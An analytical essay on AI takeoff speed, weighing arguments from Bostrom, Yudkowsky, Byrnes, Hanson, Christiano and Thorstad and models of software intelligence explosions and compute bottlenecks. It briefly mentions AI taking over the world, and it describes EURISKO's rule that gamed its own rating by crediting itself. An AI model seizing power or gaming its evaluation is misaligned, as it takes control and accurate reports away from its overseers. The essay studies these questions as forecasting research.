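Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity, considered what would happen if nanotechnology arrived before superintelligence. He expected very fast progress by the standards of the time, but not a singularity. He thought complicated machines and medical instruments would still be extremely hard to design, so it would probably be several years before nanotechnology was used to make most things.

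Bostrom also thought that nanotechnology would fairly soon lead to superintelligence, because it would make very powerful computers cheap. He guessed that researchers with good enough hardware might create superintelligence within a few years, though he allowed that the software could be very hard to write. On this account, an assembler could lead to a singularity indirectly, but only after people had designed the computers and written the programs.

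The recent experiments contain some real insights, but each fixed only a single step. Turning the microscope around largely solved the old problem of the unknown tip, and redesigning one molecule made removing silicon far more reliable. To build an assembler, engineers would still need reliable reactions for more kinds of atom, three-dimensional structures, moving parts and a way to work millions of times faster. They would then have to combine everything into a machine that can copy itself.

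Better calculations would help, but calculations can't yet replace experiments. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the molecule was slightly stronger than its new bond to the silicon, which suggests the carbon should usually go back with the molecule. In practice, it stayed on the silicon more than nine times out of ten. Simulation would have to become much more dependable before anyone, including an AI, could design an assembler on a computer and expect the first one to work.

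The remaining work therefore looks like a long series of engineering steps, and a single idea might supply one of them or make several easier. The last step could still bring a sudden change. Total output would stay tiny until the first assembler copied itself reliably, but could then grow enormously within days if there were enough materials and energy. Anyone following the error rates and the size of the structures would probably see this coming years ahead, unless the work was secret.

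## Could AI be one insight away from a sudden leap?

Better proteins and better tools for placing atoms could lead to a singularity only after several steps, first producing machines that build machines and then cheaper computers. An insight in AI would skip most of those steps, because the data centres already exist and the product is software. But the biggest ideas in AI since 2012 were each worth only about one to five years of progress, and none turned a useful assistant into something that outdoes every human researcher. People who expect a leap of that size are relying on an idea that nobody has had yet.

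### Recalcitrance and the missing piece

Bostrom set out the best-known version of this bet in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He describes the speed of a takeoff like this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort each gain requires. If effort stays the same and recalcitrance falls to a hundredth of its previous level, progress becomes a hundred times faster. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate a date from the formula, but it distinguishes two ways a takeoff could be fast. Effort could surge, for instance because AI systems contribute, or recalcitrance could collapse.

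Resistance might collapse if AI needs one key idea that nobody finds until all the other parts are finished. That idea could take AI directly from below human level to far above it. Suppose an AI needs six abilities, a typical person scores 1 on each, and the weakest ability limits the whole system. A machine that scores 1,000 on five of them and 0.1 on the sixth performs at a tenth of human level. An insight that raises the sixth to 10 takes the machine to ten times human level.

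Computers have a lopsided profile of this kind, since they easily beat us at arithmetic and memory. But the example works only if the sixth ability can't be improved in small steps for years and then improves all at once. If it can rise gradually, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, the machine will improve gradually too.

Bostrom also described a case in which resistance only looks high. A program might perform as well as the better of its two parts: a set of hand-made tricks that scores 50 and gains a point a year, and a general reasoner that scores 1 and doubles every year. For five years, outsiders see the program gain one point a year. In the sixth year the reasoner scores 64 and overtakes the tricks, and in the seventh it scores 128. This explains how a takeoff could surprise people, but it gives no reason to think such a reasoner exists. Anyone who tested the two parts separately would also notice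 the reasoner's growth before it overtook the tricks.

Bostrom has said more recently that a key insight in some laboratory could make "a big unlock".

### The argument from apes

Yudkowsky argued for a similar leap in 2008. He described an insight as abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He also drew on human evolution, and in the debate published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) he again used this argument, writing that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to make nuclear engineering and spaceflight possible, although evolution had selected for neither. Yudkowsky infers that, for some possible minds, a small change in design produces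 a huge gain in general ability.

Human history makes the gain look less sudden. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anybody farmed. The change in the brain made spaceflight possible, but it also took thousands of generations of people passing on knowledge and adding to it. An AI wouldn't have to wait that long, because most of the knowledge is already in writing. But today's language models already learn from that writing, so AI may have already made part of the leap that separated us from other apes.

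In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI whose developers find a way to make it more capable by running it on more chips in parallel. The story shows how an insight and a large stock of hardware could combine, but it is fiction and isn't evidence that such an insight is likely.

### A thousandth of the computation

The hardware matters because there may be a compute overhang. Suppose a data centre has just enough chips to run one copy of a system, and someone discovers a method that gives the same abilities with a thousandth of the computation. The data centre could then run a thousand copies on the same chips.

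Training could also take less computation. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future AI safer, makes the extreme prediction that a brain-like method could reach human-level ability with a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure comes to about 2 × 10²². A reader's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that a human brain may perform the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that this much computation cost roughly $200,000 at the time.

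The table lists the cost of all three amounts at that price and how long each run would take on the cluster in the earlier training example.

| Training run | Operations | Time on the cluster | Runs in 86 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 86 days | 1 | $13 million |
| A human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 31 hours | 67 | $200,000 |
| Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10²² | 2 hours | 1,000 | $13,000 |

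If Byrnes is right, a laboratory that can now test one idea at full scale each quarter could test a thousand, and a hobbyist could afford to test one.

However, a method that cuts the computation needed for training a thousandfold doesn't necessarily let a data centre run a thousand times as many copies. Training a language model takes computation roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training text, while the computation needed to run it depends mainly on its size. If a new method made both the model and the text about 32 times smaller, training would take a thousandth as much computation, but the data centre could run only about 32 times as many copies. If the method needed a thousandth of the text but the model stayed the same size, the number of copies wouldn't change.

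A thousandfold gain is also less dramatic when compared with the current pace. The computation behind the leading models has been growing about fourfold a year and its efficiency about threefold, which makes roughly twelvefold together. At that rate, a thousandfold gain equals

log 1,000 ÷ log 12 ≈ 2.8 years

of progress. Nearly three years of progress in a month would be astonishing, but it probably wouldn't take AI from below human level to far above it unless AI were already close. A leap of the kind Bostrom describes therefore needs a method that is different in kind, so that it can do things today's methods couldn't do with any realistic amount of hardware.

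### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Byrnes thinks the human brain proves that such a method exists. He sees the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning procedure repeated across about 100 million similar units. People use the same basic brain to learn languages, found companies and invent physics, without anyone redesigning it for each job. Researchers have dozens of theories about how the cortex does this, but none has produced a simulation with practical uses. Byrnes concludes that researchers have yet to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that large language models (LLMs) don't have it.

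He also expects the core to need very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten high-end chips for a couple of weeks. Ten chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would complete about 1.2 × 10²² operations in that time, which fits his thousandfold estimate.

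Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expects it to take two years at most, and possibly less than a week if a single training run takes the system from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He thinks the leap doesn't require AI to improve itself, and that by the time AI could do so, the leap would be nearly over.

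The brain is good evidence that a much better learner is possible, but weaker evidence that such a learner would be simple. Byrnes points out that the brain's design has to fit into our genome. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, and the brain's learning rules can take up only part of that. 750 megabytes is tiny compared with a one-terabyte AI model, but very large for a program. A design within that limit could be one elegant idea, or thousands of separate tricks that evolution collected over hundreds of millions of years.

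Byrnes replies that the tricks wouldn't delay researchers for long. Neuroscientists have already published roughly 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he thinks anyone who understood the main idea could quickly see how those details fit in. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang". The argument is plausible, but it depends on the papers describing the right details, and nobody can check that without knowing the main idea.

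### Hanson and the rest of the world

Hanson had objected to this kind of scenario in a 2014 response to Bostrom's book. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but rejected the idea that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go in weeks from losing to one person with ordinary tools to taking over the world. To do that, he argued, the project would have to improve software faster than everyone else put together, even though everyone else is already trying hard.

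Hanson's reason was that he saw intelligence as a collection of parts. A mind that does well across many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better mind needs thousands of better ones. He compared Bostrom's readers to somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. Hanson added that in nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice among reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

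Some arithmetic shows what an insight would have to do to overcome his objection. Suppose AI systems do most research, and one laboratory has 1% of the world's AI hardware. If it finds a method that makes each chip do a thousand times as much research, its capacity rises to ten times what the whole world had before, and it can do roughly ten times as much research as everyone else combined. If the method leaks and everybody adopts it, the laboratory is back to 1% of the world's capacity. A basement group with a millionth of the hardware would reach only 0.1% of the world's old capacity, even if it kept the method secret, so it would need a far larger insight or many more chips.

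Hanson's objection is strong when applied to a small group with a moderately good idea, but much weaker for a leading laboratory with a very good idea that stays secret. Byrnes's group could rent more chips. He also thinks a superintelligent AI would be good at getting them, but such an AI would exist only after the leap had happened.

Hanson did make one exception: he thought software copies of individual human brains could plausibly bring a sudden gain, because a copy that almost works isn't very useful. His exception might also cover Byrnes's brain-like method if weaker versions of it wouldn't be very useful either, but that is the subject of another long-running argument.

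### Would a weaker version come first?

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that somebody will build a very powerful AI before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one. He reasoned that a cruder version of almost anything is easier to make, and that a cruder version of a world-changing AI would have nearly as large an effect. The incredibly powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already transformed. Christiano thought history strongly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

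He also proposed a test, under which takeoff counts as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy usually grows.

Christiano answered the argument from apes by saying that evolution didn't select animals for usefulness. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the debate, identifies this as the point where he thinks the comparison fails. Chimpanzees are bad at science because nothing selected them for it. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if a general reasoning ability is valuable, they will build a crude form of it as soon as they can. Christiano also made a financial argument. If investors would pay some amount for an AI that could take over the world, someone could have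 raised half as much six months earlier for one that could transform the world but not take it over, and could have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker version nearly always comes first, but denied that its effect must be proportionate. He pointed out that nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced no useful power. He complained that people assume "before" means five years, when it could mean five days.

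His examples show that thresholds exist, but not where AI's threshold lies or how long developers will spend just below it. Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go with little new technology. However, a defender of gradual progress can reply that anybody who had charted DeepMind's internal versions would have seen steady improvement. Both accounts may be true, because progress can be smooth for the people who build a system and sudden for everybody else.

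Byrnes has a more specific answer to Christiano. His brain-like AI would learn mainly from its own experience, so weak versions would look unimpressive for a long time beside language models, which can already do a great deal because they imitate human writing. Nobody would deploy those weak versions. By the time the new AI did something language models couldn't, it would have overcome almost every obstacle to superintelligence. On this view, the success of today's AI raises the standard for being useful, which makes it more likely that the next kind will arrive without a useful weak version.

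In the first long reply to his essay, a commenter disputes this, arguing that developers would get useful results much sooner by combining an early form of the new method with language models or by letting it imitate people as well. They would also try it on huge clusters before they learned to run it on one graphics card. The commenter therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. As for simplicity, the commenter says that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's systems took years of research.

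Both sides also use Go as evidence. Byrnes compares his brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which learned from scratch, as did its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, he says, but making it far better takes very little more. The commenter found that one version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best one between hours 15 and 40 of its training, using less than three times as much computation. But measuring progress within one run can exaggerate the speed, and the commenter estimates more broadly that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Before that, Go programs had spent many years moving up through the human range.

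A 300-fold increase in hardware would be a serious obstacle for somebody who already needed the largest cluster in the world, but somebody who needed one graphics card could rent 300 of them. So how fast AI passes through the human range depends largely on how much hardware the method needs when it first reaches that range. The essay and the reply differ on that amount by a factor of thousands.

### Thorstad's objection

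In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that anyone has given enough evidence for a leap. He thinks extraordinary claims about growth need extraordinary evidence, and that it isn't enough to show that rapid growth is physically possible or to offer a few suggestive considerations.

According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad finds that many of Bostrom's examples are just plausible descriptions of AI improving quickly. Others restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that we could be a single leap of software insight away from an intelligence explosion. This gives people who don't already believe the conclusion no reason to accept it.

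The complaint is fair. The example of the six abilities describes what would happen *if* one missing piece held everything back, and we could tell the same story about almost any unsolved problem. Cancer researchers may be one insight away from curing every tumour, but describing that breakthrough isn't evidence that it is near.

A reader of Harris's summary asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of the leap itself. A small model that learned far more than usual from the same data would be evidence, and so would a new method whose advantage grew unusually fast with scale. The human brain is also evidence because it shows that a better learner exists, and Thorstad's complaint doesn't apply to this part of Byrnes's case. The claims that need further support are that such a learner is simple, runs on little compute and can be perfected quickly.

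Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. This is a good reason to expect large insights to become rarer, but a weaker reason to expect insights to become smaller, because an idea that everyone has missed for seventy years could still be enormous.

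### Does investment use up overhangs or enlarge them?

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when companies spend vast sums on AI. Critics of sudden takeoff think this spending removes the conditions for a leap, because companies that search hard for improvements leave fewer large gaps for a single discovery to fill. They make the same argument about unused resources. Bostrom imagined a human-level AI that could read very fast and would learn an enormous amount once it had access to the internet. One objection was that developers would surely have already used all that text to reach human level, and would have bought extra hardware too if it helped.

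The critics were right about text. Developers trained their models on much of the internet while the models were still far below human level, and no AI has since made a sudden leap by reading it for the first time.

The same logic doesn't work for hardware, because spending adds to the stock. If the computation available for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it grows by a factor of

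4⁵ = 1,024

in five years. A missing insight that somebody finds in 2026 would therefore have about a thousand times as much computation to work with as the same insight in 2021. The chips aren't idle, since companies use them for existing models, but a company that owned a much better method could switch them over in days.

Investment in AI probably leaves fewer ideas to discover, but it also increases what any remaining idea could do as soon as it is found. Leaps should therefore become less likely each year, but larger if they happen. The size of the data centres alone doesn't settle the argument for either side.

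It also matters where the money goes. Byrnes compares the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. He doesn't know whether billions of dollars would have produced a proof by now, or whether the proof will be long. He admits that cheap, profitable breakthroughs rarely come much later than they could have, though his examples include wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. But most AI spending goes into language models. If the missing idea lies elsewhere, that spending builds the hardware without funding a search in the right place.

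According to a comment on *Foom and Doom 1*, newer alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match it but don't substantially exceed it. The commenter infers that these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replies that the bottleneck could belong to the whole approach, which is what Byrnes would expect. The results count against a large insight among designs similar to the transformer, but provide little evidence about very different ones.

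A third commenter argues that if language models stall, there is no special reason to expect a better method soon, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's central procedure. Someone replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford training runs that use as much computation as a human lifetime, so past failure is weaker evidence than it seems. But they didn't think such reasons alone should put the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

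### What happened up to late 2026

Since the main arguments are now between one and two decades old, we can compare them with what happened.

Hanson was right that hardware is important. He wrote in 2014 that good software ideas mostly wait until hardware is cheap enough to support them, and growth in computation has since contributed more to language models than better algorithms have. Yudkowsky claimed in 1998 that the world's existing computers would be enough, and nobody has come close to showing that. But Hanson thought that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and that a better learner would have to be better at hundreds of separate kinds of learning. Developers have since made AI better at coding, translation, mathematics and much else by training one general kind of network on more data. That looks more like Yudkowsky's single widely useful ability than Hanson's thousands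 of modules. The transformer's large advantage over older networks also counts against Hanson's view that architecture hardly matters.

Competition has gone the way Hanson and Christiano expected. No project has out-innovated the rest of the world, leads at the top of Epoch AI's index have usually been short, and the leading systems came from large companies with huge budgets. Christiano has cited Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. Byrnes thought Christiano was counting this view as a mistake, but a commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* points out that Christiano didn't call it a failed prediction. It can't have failed yet, because Yudkowsky was talking about AI more powerful than anything that exists.

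Weaker systems have clearly been useful, as Christiano predicted. Coding agents have spread quickly even though they still need supervision. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected prototypes to be far ahead of anything on the market, and thought regulation and bureaucracy would stop early AI from having much effect on the economy. Regulation has hardly slowed the use of AI in software, but his prediction about the economy as a whole still stands. He expected growth to look ordinary until very near the end, and world output is still growing far too slowly to double in four years. Christiano's test remains open because it concerns a period that may not have started.

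The record suggests that the kind of AI built so far improves gradually. How far this counts against a leap depends on whether the next kind of AI will resemble it. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He disagrees, so he regards the models' steady improvement as nearly irrelevant. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, the interviewer had been surprised by how capable Anthropic's coding agent had become, but Byrnes still expected a qualitatively different, brain-like AI to follow.

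Part of his position can be tested. He predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and build it to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help, and if one does, he is wrong about their limits. His claims about the new method are much harder to test. In 2025 he guessed that it was 5 to 25 years away, and he expects it to look obscure and unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence. We would therefore expect to see a year without visible progress whether he is right or no such method exists.

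Small experiments are the best place to look for evidence that distinguishes the two views. If Byrnes is right, someone with a few chips and very little data should eventually train a system that learns a new skill about as efficiently as a person does. If the commenter who answered him is right, the first impressive results will come from large clusters and will probably also use language models.

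## Could better software feed on itself without new hardware?

Byrnes expects the leap he predicts to be nearly over before AI could take over AI research. A breakthrough could instead start a loop in which AI does the research. If AI progress then keeps speeding up while hardware stays the same, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

Lenat's EURISKO, one of the first programs that could improve its own rules of thumb, looked very promising around 1980, but its improvements slowed and eventually stopped. It designed the fleets with which Lenat won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat steered it between runs, though, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. One rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. EURISKO shows that a program can rewrite itself without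 setting off runaway improvement, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable program would do.

### When a loop gains speed

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows in this case because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last but only doubles the number of researchers.

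If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the infinite series takes eight months in total.

A formula covers both cases. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research a fixed amount of hardware can do, and let R be the research input. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^a × S^(−b),

where the growth rate is a percentage per year and k is a constant. The exponent a would be 1 if twice as many researchers always made twice as much progress, and it is lower if they get in each other's way. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find as software improves. The returns to software research are r = a/b. When a is 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

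While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, R rises in proportion to S, because software that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The formula becomes

growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b).

Growth speeds up if a is larger than b, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that a is 1 and that the first doubling takes a month.

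| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the whole endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 54 months | never ends |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | never ends |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | never ends |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 months | 7.7 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

Values of r just above and just below 1 give similar results at first. Even with r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the best systems' current yearly progress from software and hardware combined. The difference between r values is even smaller if AI researchers duplicate much of each other's work. With that duplication set at a = 0.5 and with r = 1.25, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 15 months.

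The last column describes infinite progress in a finite time, which nobody expects. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that feedback in AI comes in steps, because each improved system has to be built and trained before it can help with the next. He calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so progress can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite. Ord therefore regards faster-than-exponential growth without a mathematical singularity as the default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

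This doesn't rule out a technological singularity, because one could happen without anything becoming infinite. But it does make the later, fastest doublings in the table the least believable. If r is 1.25, the tenth doubling would take less than nine days, and AI systems would have to design, train and deploy their successors within that time.

### What one breakthrough would do to the loop

Suppose AI already does all the research, and someone finds an idea that makes software ten times better overnight. The effect depends on r. If r is 1.25 and the series had 7.7 months left to run, the breakthrough would cut that to 4.9 months, and a thousandfold gain would cut it to 1.9. In both cases, the breakthrough brings forward an explosion that was already coming.

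If r is 0.8, the next doubling after the tenfold gain takes 1.8 months instead of one. There are ten times as many AI researchers, but further improvements are more than ten times as hard to find.

That calculation may underestimate a really new idea, which could open a field where nobody has made the easy gains yet. If improvements stay as hard to find as before while the number of AI researchers rises tenfold, the next doubling takes three days. With r at 0.8, each doubling after that takes longer than the last, but about 13 of them, a 10,000-fold gain, would fit into the next five months. Without the breakthrough they would take four years. People living through this might well call it a singularity, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

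Hanson distinguished in 1998 between a one-time gain, however large, and faster growth. A company that halves its costs this year hasn't found a way to halve them every year. To trigger a lasting acceleration, a breakthrough has to change the feedback loop, either by completing the automation of research or by raising r from below 1 to above 1.

Automating the last few tasks in AI research could matter more than their small share of the work suggests. Suppose AI can do 95% of the tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining 5%, which, as Eth and Davidson point out, gets 20 times as much human effort as before. If progress needs every task in fixed proportions, research output can't rise more than 20-fold, however many AI systems do the rest. An idea that lets AI do the last 5% removes this limit, although users might notice only a modest improvement.

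The ceiling is much higher if extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another. In Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the most that unlimited AI labour can do is multiply research by

h^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With h at 5%, a σ of zero gives the factor of 20. Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 gives about 2,200. In his model AI never automates research completely, and an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. No single breakthrough then completes the automation, because there is no last step.

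An idea could raise r by making later ideas easier to find, for instance by letting researchers accurately predict a new method's performance without training a large model. Nobody has shown that such an idea exists. But r may already be above 1, in which case ordinary progress could start the explosion. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument doesn't depend on any sudden jump in ability.

### Estimates of r

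Before AI takes over the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every nine months and total research doubles every 12.6 months, r is 1.4. A high r therefore means that a field gets a lot of progress for each increase in effort, not that it moves fast.

Eth and Davidson report the figure of 1.4 as the central estimate by Epoch AI's researchers for computer vision. The Epoch researchers measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and they applied similar methods to four other fields. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for language models, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made their own estimate from computer-vision data. The table takes these results from Eth and Davidson and from Tadepalli.

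| Field and researchers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, Epoch AI | 1.6 | not reported |
| Computer chess, Epoch AI | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| SAT solving, Epoch AI | 3.5 | not reported |
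| Linear programming, Epoch AI | 1.1 | not reported |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most reported ranges extend below 1. The reinforcement-learning figure measures how much data a method needs, not how much computation.

Eth and Davidson's own best guess for r is higher, at about 1 to 4. They reason that the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which might double r, and new abilities, which might double it again. The second adjustment is little more than a guess, but the first has some support, since Anthropic informally estimated that such later improvements were worth as much as a threefold increase in training computation each year.

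They also made a very broad estimate of r, which they say readers should take with "an especially large grain of salt". The median textbook algorithm in Sherry and Thompson's study improved by 28% a year on problems with a billion items, while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4. The caution is warranted, because on problems with a thousand items the median algorithm improved by only 6% a year, which would put r below 1.

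Nearly all these numbers may be too high because researchers had more computing power every year during the periods studied. If the added computing power contributed to better software, the studies overestimate how much people contributed, and r would be lower on fixed hardware.

### How fast and how far

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning. They calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

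The condition that r stays put is a demanding one. When a is 1, a G-fold improvement in software multiplies the pace by

G^(1 − 1/r).

With r at 1.9, progress becomes ten times as fast after software has improved about 130-fold. With r at 1.2, at the low end of the range, the same speedup requires a millionfold improvement, so the explosion would become dramatic only if software had that much room to improve.

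Fixed hardware limits how far software can improve, and Eth and Davidson use the human brain as a rough guide to that limit. They estimate that a person's learning from birth to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ operations, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 took nearly 10²⁶. Training would have to become about 100 times as efficient just to match the brain. If progress stopped there, the pace of progress would have roughly doubled with r at 1.2 and risen almost ninefold with r at 1.9.

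But the brain probably isn't the limit. Eth and Davidson argue that humans are simply the first animals clever enough to do science, and there is no reason to think evolution stopped at the best possible design. They also expect the first AI systems able to automate research to need much more training than today's, which would leave more room to improve efficiency. They concede that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how early that decline begins.

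### When the researchers run out of chips

The model so far includes only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power, and fixed hardware provides a limited amount. A compute bottleneck would limit the speed of research no matter how many researchers there were.

Suppose that research output depends on L, the number of researchers, and K, the hardware available for experiments, like this:

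output = 2KL / (K + L).

If both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as many researchers raise it to 1.82, a hundred times as many raise it to 1.98, and even an infinite number can only double it. In the growth model, this limit prevents an explosion. Once R has doubled, it can't rise further, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows even if r is 3.

The formula belongs to a family that economists use to describe how well one input replaces another. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in this example. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the outcome depends on it. If the elasticity is above 1, enough thinking can make up for fixed hardware, and an explosion happens when r is above 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by the share of research that depends on labour has to exceed 1, so r must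 be above 2 when that share is one half. If it is below 1, there is a ceiling like the one in the example. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and employees, which is how easily one can replace the other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by using a lot more of it per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

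By that test, researchers can substitute for computing power, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the biggest AI models also grew much larger over the same period, and researchers may need experiments on a similar scale to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, because the models had grown faster than the price of computing power had fallen. The second estimate gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

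Even after allowing for errors in the data, the estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, each more than two standard errors away, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement. They differ because they count different things as inputs, and 27 yearly observations aren't enough to determine which inputs should count.

The data also have a serious weakness, because companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate by Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024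 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Eth and Davidson had already offered several replies to the general objection, including that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu's second version shows the limit of this reply. Better algorithms also make the leading models more capable, so if useful experiments have to keep up with those models, researchers can't run any more of them than before.

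Another reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that had used less than a thousandth of the computation. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but a fixed thousandfold reduction in computation doesn't remove the bottleneck. The company could run a thousand times as many experiments, but its hardware would still limit the number. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. They might, but small experiments have misled good researchers before, as with the 2020 advice on model size.

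Abundant AI labour could also waste less computing power, by finding bugs before an experiment starts and stopping the experiment as soon as the answer is clear. It could do work that needs few large experiments, such as improving the software around a model. Eth and Davidson even suggest that AI researchers with plenty of time and few chips might abandon today's methods and design intelligent programs by hand. These suggestions are all plausible and would help, but nobody has measured how much.

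Chan and colleagues write that, on the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more computation as the largest training runs grow, and it is unclear whether they do. To find out, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that a company give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, though it says this would be expensive. It also suggests a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

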